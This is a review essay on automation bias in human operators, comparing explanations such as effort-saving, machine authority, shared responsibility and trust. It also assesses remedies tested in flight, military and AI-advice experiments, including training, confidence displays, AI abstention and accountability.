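When Mosier and Skitka named automation bias in 1996, they offered two explanations besides saving effort. People may believe the machine's judgement is better than their own, or they may put in less effort because the machine shares the job, as members of a group often do. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues combined all three explanations in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army. They also gave a large role to trust, which an operator can develop by working with an aid.

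Any of these could lead a pilot to obey a false fire warning without looking at the gauges, so researchers cannot identify the cause from the error alone. They need to study situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

If computers have a special authority, people should follow a computer's advice more readily than the same advice from a person. Under the effort explanation, there is no reason for the source to matter, as long as checking the advice takes the same work.

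Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen. People loaf when they think the group can manage without them, so a hard task that makes them feel needed should reduce loafing. In a 1982 experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, people in groups of nine loafed when listing uses for a knife, which is easy, but not when listing uses for a detached doorknob. By contrast, the effort explanation predicts that people with decision aids will ease off more on harder tasks, because they have more work to avoid.

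If people learn trust from experience, they should rely on an aid more after it succeeds and less after it fails, even if checking it takes as much effort as before. A cognitive miser would not do this, but a motivated tactician would, because the aid's reliability affects whether checking is worthwhile. One theory defines trust as the operator's estimate of that reliability. Trust is therefore a separate explanation only when it doesn't match the aid's record, or when it changes people's behaviour even though relying on the aid saves them no effort.

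### The questionnaire in Skitka's simulator study

After the simulated flights, Skitka asked the students who had used an aid whether it had helped them respond more accurately and whether it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. They also estimated how often it had failed to announce an event and how often it had given a wrong directive. The table shows how the answers of 39 students correlated with their errors.

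| Student's answer | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid improved my accuracy | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| The aid took over responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka's discussion mistakenly reverses this in one place, saying that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

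The first row seems to support the authority explanation, the second shared responsibility, and the last two trust. With 39 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.66 for a correlation of 0.44, from 0.34 to 0.76 for 0.59, and from 0.44 to 0.81 for 0.66. The positive correlations are therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but the sample is far too small to show that giving up responsibility matters more than believing in the aid's accuracy.

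The correlations also cannot establish what caused the errors, because the students answered the questions after the task. A student who had obeyed every message might well agree that she had off-loaded responsibility, even if she had only wanted to save effort. The negative correlations could also reflect reverse causation. A student who kept checking the gauges would make fewer errors and discover more of the aid's failures, which could have lowered her opinion of it. Skitka reports that students who found the task easier made more commission errors, as social loafing would predict, but obeying the aid may have made the task feel easier.

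The students' average estimates of the aid's reliability are harder to reconcile with the authority explanation. They thought the aid announced about 81% of events and gave correct directives about 82% of the time, but the true figure for both was 94%. Although they underestimated the aid, they followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives.

These estimates also make the errors look less like a sensible way to save effort. By the formula for when a check is worthwhile, a student who thinks 18% of directives are wrong should glance at the gauge unless the effort outweighs 18% of the value of a correct response. At the aid's true reliability, the threshold would be only 6%. However, the students made these estimates after the flights and may have thought the aid more reliable while using it.

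### Students who preferred their own answers to a better aid's

In the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues, an operator compares how reliable she thinks the aid is with how reliable she thinks she is. She can misjudge both. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aid is right 85% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. If she rates the aid correctly but rates herself at 90%, she will ignore the aid although it is better than she is, and she would still ignore it if it improved to 88%.

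The framework also includes effort, which rises when people think their work is necessary and the result matters, and falls when they are tired, bored or busy with other tasks. An aid that seems better than its user can make her feel dispensable and so reduce her effort, which is how the framework connects trust with social loafing.

To test how people compare themselves with an aid, the researchers showed students about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. Each appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a camouflaged soldier. The students said whether they had seen a soldier and how sure they were. They then saw the answer of an aid, which they believed was a program that looked for contrasts in the picture.

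Afterwards, the students chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's. They would receive a 50-cent coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had learned that the aid did far better than them, 81% chose their own answers. In a related study by Moes and others, 67% of students chose their own answers after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

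The effort explanation does not predict this, because both choices took the same amount of work. The authority explanation predicts the opposite. But choosing her own answers cost a student little. If she was right 70% of the time and the aid 85%, she lost an average of 75 cents, and she might have thought that a fair price for being paid for her own work.

Some of the students' written reasons fit this interpretation. Almost a quarter said they trusted themselves more than the aid, but others thought it fairer to be paid for their own performance. In one experiment, 24 of the students who believed their aid was another person (44%) gave a moral reason of this kind, compared with nine (17%) of those with a machine. The students apparently felt freer to profit from a machine's work than from a person's. In a group whose aid had done about as well as they had, 71% said that choosing the aid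 would not have earned them more. That gave them no reason to choose the aid, but it does not explain why they preferred their own performance. Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that they wanted to feel in control.

Before one experiment, the students expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 pictures and a human aid to make 46, although they knew that neither was perfect. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) reported results from nearly 275 students, apparently including those in these experiments. The students said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but they neglected the automated aids more.

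The researchers propose that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever fail. A machine's mistakes would then stand out more than a person's, and people would lose confidence in the machine faster. It would have authority only until its user saw it fail. The schema is an assumption that accounts for the results, and it still needs a direct test. People may also neglect advice regardless of its source. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants simultaneous advice on X-ray images from an automated aid and a supposed human, and found high disuse of both.

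### Whether seeing the advice first reverses the result

In another experiment with the Fort Sill photographs, the students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Dzindolet and colleagues estimate that these students were wrong 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. They conclude that overreliance was now more common than neglect, because the advice came early enough to replace the students' own thinking.

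The comparison does not support that conclusion. Anyone who gives an aid any weight will do worse when it is wrong. A student who always followed an aid that was right 90% of the time might be behaving sensibly, but would be wrong every time the aid was wrong and never when it was right. The number of errors also depends on how often the aid fails. If the aid were right for 90 of 100 pictures, the error rates being compared would produce 2.7 errors on the pictures where it was wrong and 11.7 on those where it was right. There is also no figure for students without an aid, who would have missed some of the same soldiers.

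Applying the framework to combat, Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that overreliance may not exist at all among soldiers, because mistakes can be fatal and soldiers should therefore be motivated to work hard and rely on themselves. They mention Gulf War soldiers who turned off their automated systems. Two years after the framework was published, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado relied on the computer even though their own lives seemed to be at stake. But they were following their training, so the case does not show that they wanted to avoid work.

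### Trust and the aid's record

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe trust as an attitude that guides but does not completely determine how much people rely on automation. They also say that trust helps people manage machines too complex to understand fully. Trust is therefore partly a way of saving effort, since someone who trusts an aid does not have to work out each time whether it is right.

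Dzindolet and colleagues summarise experiments in which John Lee and Neville Moray tested how trust responds to failure. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could easily switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely switched within a session, although they would be expected to if failures lowered their trust and they acted on it. Their choices did depend on how capable they thought the automation was compared with themselves.

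In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail early on kept checking more thoroughly than the others, even as their trust in it recovered. The checks took the same work in both groups, so a wish to avoid effort alone does not explain the difference. Trust ratings do not fully explain it either. Perhaps the failure taught the students that the aid could be wrong, and they remembered that after they came to trust it again.

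### An interface as a moral buffer

An operator may also defer to an aid because she does not want to feel responsible for the decision. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the harm they do. The interface may keep the victims out of sight, or the user may come to see the computer as having made the decision.

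Cummings bases her argument about the effect of distance on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told people to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By her figures, 70% refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% did when the victim was somewhere else. She applies this to missiles that a controller can redirect from more than 1,000 miles away. She also criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it could make planning an attack feel like a game.

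Cummings illustrates how people shift decisions to a computer with APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it as one source of advice. Cummings fears that if its estimates keep proving accurate, overworked staff may start to treat its output as the decision and tell themselves that the computer turned off the life support. She suggests that people in a team may also come to treat the computer as another member to whom they can pass responsibility.

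If this argument is right, people will defer more when a decision is distressing, even if checking is easy and they do not think the machine knows better. The effort and authority explanations do not imply this. But Cummings offers no experiment that tests this prediction. A missile controller is just as far from the target without a recommendation on the screen, so the effect of distance is not an effect of the decision aid. A proper test would keep the distance the same and add or remove the recommendation.

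The other evidence Cummings cites is indirect. Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This does not show that the students felt less responsible for their own decisions or checked them less. Cummings also writes that participants in the simulator study by Skitka and colleagues "almost always" followed wrong directives, but on average they followed about two-thirds of them.

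### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that directly compared human and AI advisers. In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

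Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively trained and tested for the task or still being trained and tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. The table shows how often people changed their answers.

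| Adviser | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one (p < 0.001). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to the cadets or to the young, educated public, and how well tested the adviser was said to be made no significant difference to the latter group either. In the full public sample of 9,000 people, the differences between advisers were significant, so there may be a small preference for AI. The paper's descriptive tables give overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in its text, without explanation, so the comparisons between advisers are more dependable than the percentages.

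Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias on the easier pictures, where people could see everything they needed to reject wrong AI advice. Using a model, they estimate that when the advice on these pictures was wrong, cadets changed to the wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. They also report figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they include cases where the advice was right.

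Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it, though they accept that their study cannot prove this. Skill at the task may be a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who recognises an aircraft has a good reason to reject wrong advice, whatever they think of AI. The cadets' advantage remained when the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. AI chatbots also became common in the three years between the surveys, which makes it harder to attribute the cadets' advantage to their military education and training.

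In the aircraft test, general attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is a problem for a simple trust explanation, and it conflicts with Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, in which trust in AI strongly predicted behaviour. A difference in procedure may explain the conflict. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before they had thought about a puzzle, while everyone in the aircraft test had to commit to an answer first.

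Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct AI advice, in about 45% of cases in both groups. This figure cannot measure rejection alone. They counted everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, which appears to include people whose answer already matched the advice. If about half of the advice was correct, 45% of all cases would be about 90% of the cases with correct advice, and many of those people had already given the correct answer.

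### Which findings separate the explanations

Some of these results, and some from earlier experiments, are difficult for at least one explanation.

| Finding | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|
| Students chose to be paid for their own answers although the aid's were better | Effort and authority |
| Students who read that a computer and the gauges were equally reliable favoured neither | Authority |
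| Volunteers who only had to watch an automated engine system detected its failures well | Shared responsibility, and effort if people always save it |
| Students made fewer of the necessary checks on harder faults | Shared responsibility |
| Cadets responded to an adviser's stated testing, but not significantly to whether it was an AI | Authority and effort |
| Operators of the juice plant rarely changed their settings after a failure | Trust that follows each success or failure |

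The authority explanation is the weakest if it means that people defer to a computer because it is a computer. A more modest version, that people overestimate a machine they have not yet seen fail, remains plausible but is hard to distinguish from misplaced trust. Shared responsibility has little direct support. The evidence that people make less effort when they share a task comes mainly from human groups, and the strongest correlation in Skitka's questionnaire may only reflect what obedient students had done.

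The basic errors are consistent with every explanation. A student who misses a red gauge because the aid gives no warning may be saving effort, deferring to the machine, leaving the monitoring to it or trusting its record. The effect of payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment is almost as ambiguous, because money may also make people feel more responsible for their answers.

People's beliefs about how reliable the aid is, and how reliable they are themselves, explain the widest range of results, because they can account for both following a bad aid and ignoring a good one. But these beliefs do not explain why the students in Skitka's study, who thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, so often followed it when a glance at an accurate gauge would have shown them the error.

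## What reduces the unwanted changes, and what does not

Designers and trainers can try to prevent people from relying too much on an aid without first establishing why they do. Remedies can try to change what people watch, how far they search, how they weigh the advice, or how much they care about being right. Skitka tested several remedies in one experiment, in the simulator she had used to compare students with and without an aid.

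### A second person at the controls

Airline pilots fly in crews, so a colleague watching the same instruments is an obvious safeguard. Skitka recruited 144 students; 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs. All of them had the aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives over four simulated flights. In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and also worked through 75 multiplication problems that simulated navigation and radio work.

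On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

Skitka gives no separate averages for pairs and individuals, but the size of the experiment limits how much a partner could have helped. If two people watched independently, a pair would miss an event only when both missed it. Individuals would then have missed about 2.6 events and pairs about 1.1, for an average of 1.85. With 48 crews of each kind, that gap would have been four times its standard error, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected it, though a benefit of half an event could easily have gone undetected.

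The partners therefore probably did not watch independently. Both could expect the aid to announce events, each could leave the watching to the other, and the co-pilot had sums to do. Unlike airline crews, these students had not practised challenging each other's readings. Skitka says that automation bias also persisted among pilots in a companion simulation at NASA Ames, but every crew there had two people, so the simulation could not show whether the second person helped. Adding a second crew member only to check the computer is also expensive.

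### A display that responds to where people look

An eye tracker can detect that an operator has not looked at a change on the screen, and the display can then point it out. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, built a display that did this by fixed rules for a mission commander protecting a convoy with three drones. If enemy fire destroyed a drone, for example, and the commander did not notice within three seconds, the display added a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. It added nothing if she was looking at the right place.

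Twenty-five people, mostly students with military training, were assigned to run one simulated mission with these cues and one without. Interruptions took them away from the screens twice in each mission. Their scores combined the convoy's remaining health, the time they took and the late air strikes they reported. Scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but only among people whose first mission had no cues. Those who started with the cues scored about the same both times.

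Jei and colleagues suggest that people may need some familiarity with the task before the cues help. Practice could also produce this pattern, even if the cues helped both groups equally. If the cues add ten points and a second attempt adds another ten, someone who gets the cues only on the second attempt improves by 20 points. Someone who gets them only on the first attempt scores the same both times, because the gain from practice offsets the loss of the cues. However, 25 people are too few to establish that the cues helped both groups equally.

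The cues had few drawbacks. They made no significant difference to how quickly people decided after an interruption, and 88% of participants did not notice them. However, the eye tracker could not be calibrated properly for two people, which would be a serious problem in a command post.

The display also had an advantage over a real one, because the simulation generated every important change and the software could point to all of them. A working aid can point only to changes it has detected, so it would not help with the undetected events that cause omission errors. Operators might even stop checking anything that has no cue. The experiment did not withhold cues to test this, and its participants were not working commanders.

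### Telling people to check

The crew experiment also tested three ways of making people search. A third of the crews received the usual instructions, which said they could verify the aid's directives against the gauges and the map. Another third received an order to verify every directive. The remaining third received the same order, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" with each directive.

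| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with teaching about the two errors | 2.59 |

The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. It appeared with both right and wrong directives, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. Ordering students to verify also had no significant effect by itself. Teaching them about the errors reduced commission errors but had no significant effect on omission errors, although the lesson covered both.

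Skitka reports that the taught crews made fewer commission errors than either of the other groups, but her F statistic of 12.80 looks too large. With 32 crews in each group, her averages and standard deviations give an F of about 3.8, and a value that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The printed figure may be the mean square, an intermediate step in the calculation, which comes to about 12.6.

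By the corrected figures, the taught crews still made 1.25 fewer errors than crews with the usual instructions (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 2.2). They also made 0.72 fewer errors than crews who only had to verify, but that difference could be due to chance. Even the taught crews followed 43% of the wrong directives.

The two errors may respond differently to training because avoiding them requires different habits. A wrong directive appears at a definite moment, so a student who has learned to doubt the aid knows when to check the gauge. To catch an event that the aid does not announce, she has to keep checking the gauges through long periods when nothing happens, while also doing the joystick task. A lesson can give her a reason to do this, but she still has to divide the same limited attention between the two tasks.

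The lesson takes only a few minutes. Skitka does not report whether the extra care made the taught students respond more slowly or track less accurately. None of the participants was a trained pilot.

Other methods have people look for evidence against an explanation instead of just telling them to check. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012) reviewed such methods for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In one experiment on intelligence analysis, people listed competing hypotheses in a matrix with the evidence for each. This reduced their tendency to favour evidence that confirmed their existing view, but only if they had no experience of intelligence analysis.

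Asking people for alternatives can also make them more certain. In an experiment on hindsight, people who had to think of two other ways that events could have turned out became less convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, but those who had to think of ten became more convinced. Apparently they took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. A pilot who struggles to think of another cause for a fire warning might similarly conclude that no other cause is likely.

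A change in the display worked better with experienced people. Naval intelligence analysts read scenarios that came with a likely explanation of what the enemy was doing. Those who received the intelligence as graphics considered more evidence against that explanation than those who received it as text. The graphics required no extra step, unlike a matrix or a list of alternatives.

### Training in which the aid fails

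Trainers can also let people see the aid fail. In the 2012 life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure later accepted fewer wrong diagnoses, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

What people learn from an aid's failures seems to depend on which kind of failure they experience. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors. The experience did not affect how they checked the aid's diagnoses or how often they followed wrong ones.

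This is the reverse of Skitka's result, in which a lesson reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Reading a description of missed events evidently did little to keep her students scanning, whereas experiencing missed alarms kept Bahner and colleagues' participants scanning. But that experience did not make them doubt a diagnosis. They seem to have judged the aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately.

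Trainers would therefore have to demonstrate each important kind of failure, but a brittle aid may fail in ways they have not thought of. Too many staged failures could also lead people to neglect a good aid, although trust recovered after the single early failure in the 2012 experiment.

Mosier and colleagues recommend in their 2012 review that airlines include automation failures in regular simulator training. They also suggest that pilots switch the automation off on routine flights to practise flying by hand. They acknowledge that both ideas may be controversial, because airlines and manufacturers may prefer full automation for its reliability and efficiency. The laboratory evidence covers only a few hours, while pilots may work for months between training sessions with an aid that rarely fails.

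### Showing how sure the aid is

Even a well-trained operator needs some sign of which messages to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display meant to provide one. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The pilots who saw this measure had significantly fewer stalls.

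An invented example shows why this information is useful. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time overall, and a check catches 80% of errors. Half of the aid's messages carry high confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half carry low confidence and are right 45% of the time.

| Pilot's policy | Checks in 100 messages | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every message | 0 | 30 |
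| Checks every message | 100 | 6 |
| Checks half of the messages at random | 50 | 18 |
| Checks the low-confidence messages | 50 | 8 |

The pilot who checks only the low-confidence messages avoids 22 of the 24 errors that checking everything would prevent, with half the work. But this works only if the aid's confidence reflects its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, she would do no better than by checking a random half of the messages, and if the aid were most confident when it was wrong, she would do even worse. The flight planner that Layton and colleagues tested treated weather forecasts as certain, so it would probably have displayed high confidence in its poor route.

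Displaying the aid's confidence is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on trained operators who had to respond quickly, although the stalls happened in a simulator. It gives the pilot one more thing to read when she may have only seconds to act. When the aid's confidence is low, she also has to find the answer herself, as she would with a status display that made no recommendation.

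Designers of AI aids often add explanations to the advice. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies for *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025). They warn that explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals.

### Aids that sometimes decline to advise

An aid that can estimate its confidence can also withhold advice when that confidence is low. With the invented aid above, the operator would receive 27.5 fewer wrong messages in every 100, but also 22.5 fewer right ones. She would need to know that the aid had withheld its advice. If a fire detector gave no signal when its confidence was low, the crew could not tell this from an all-clear and might make an omission error.

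Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an aid that abstains. Their 455 online participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, read advice written by the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could then change their choice.

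One group always received advice from the AI. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and saw the message "No advice available." on two of the first six decisions. For the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone to take a good option they had not chosen. The table shows how often people accepted that advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
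|---|---|---|
| Rated their financial expertise highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention affected the two kinds of participant differently (p = 0.027), although the fall among those with lower self-ratings was not significant by itself. The effects cancelled out across the whole sample, and people accepted the advice about 64% of the time both with and without abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues found signs that abstention helped the self-rated experts by sparing them some of the mental work of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement.

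The results do not show whether abstaining reduces commission errors, because participants never received a wrong recommendation. The software withheld good advice at random. If abstention makes confident people more receptive to the advice they do get, they may also accept more wrong advice. Participants also had no deadline, and the experts were self-rated.

### An answer before the advice

A designer can delay advice until the person has given an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. Their 199 participants made choices about nutrition with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice immediately, along with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs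 that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoyed mental effort also benefited more than others.

Answering before seeing advice does not stop people from switching to it. In the abstention experiment, all participants chose an option and rated their confidence in it before the advice appeared. When the AI always gave advice, participants with lower self-ratings switched to its suggestion 73% of the time. Some of them had already chosen one of the two good options and switched to the other.

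People can also rely too little on an aid. The students who searched the Fort Sill photographs before seeing the aid's answers mostly preferred to be paid for their own answers, even when the aid's were better. An operator who settles on an answer first may keep the aid from influencing her search but then reject good advice.

Some users may also not have the extra time. A luggage screener can inspect an image before the advice appears, and in Rieger and Manzey's experiments, inspecting first protected people with an aid from the effects of a shorter time limit. But a pilot close to a stall would lose seconds by working out an answer that the aid could already display. The experiments used short time limits in a laboratory, so they do not show whether trained operators would tolerate the delay in urgent work.

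### Making people answer for their decisions

If people skip checks because they do not care enough about the result, they should check more when they have to justify what they did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a flight simulator, in a study that Mosier and colleagues summarise in their 2012 review. Some students were accountable for their speed, accuracy or overall performance, and others were not accountable for anything.

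Unlike Skitka's lesson, making students accountable for accuracy or overall performance reduced both omission and commission errors. Accountable students also verified more information. Response times did not differ between the groups, so the extra checks seem to have taken hardly any time. Accountability gave students a reason to keep watching throughout the flight, whether or not the aid had displayed a message.

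The same approach did not work on experienced airline pilots. In a 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that the researchers would monitor and evaluate their use of the automation and interview them about it afterwards. They told the others that no performance data could be recorded because a computer had broken down. To make this convincing, they turned off the monitors at the observation station and pointed the video camera away. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

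However, some pilots in the study said afterwards that they had felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation. These pilots were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors. The 2012 review concludes that accountability works on professionals only when they hold themselves accountable.

That conclusion rests on a comparison the researchers made after seeing the results. The pilots also described their feelings only after the flights, so a pilot who had just checked everything carefully might well report a strong sense of accountability. The imposed version may also have failed because professional pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, and a promised interview may add little. Some pilots in the unmonitored group may still have felt that the researchers were judging them.

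Payment combined with feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, but most operators already have stronger reasons to be right than a small payment.

Accountability can also encourage the wrong behaviour. An operator who expects to defend her decision may find it safer to follow the computer, since following a recommendation is easier to justify than acting on a hunch that turned out to be wrong. Whether she checks its advice may therefore depend on what her employer asks about afterwards. The 2012 review advises airlines to hold pilots accountable for how they reach decisions, and to teach them which indicators to check and where to find them.
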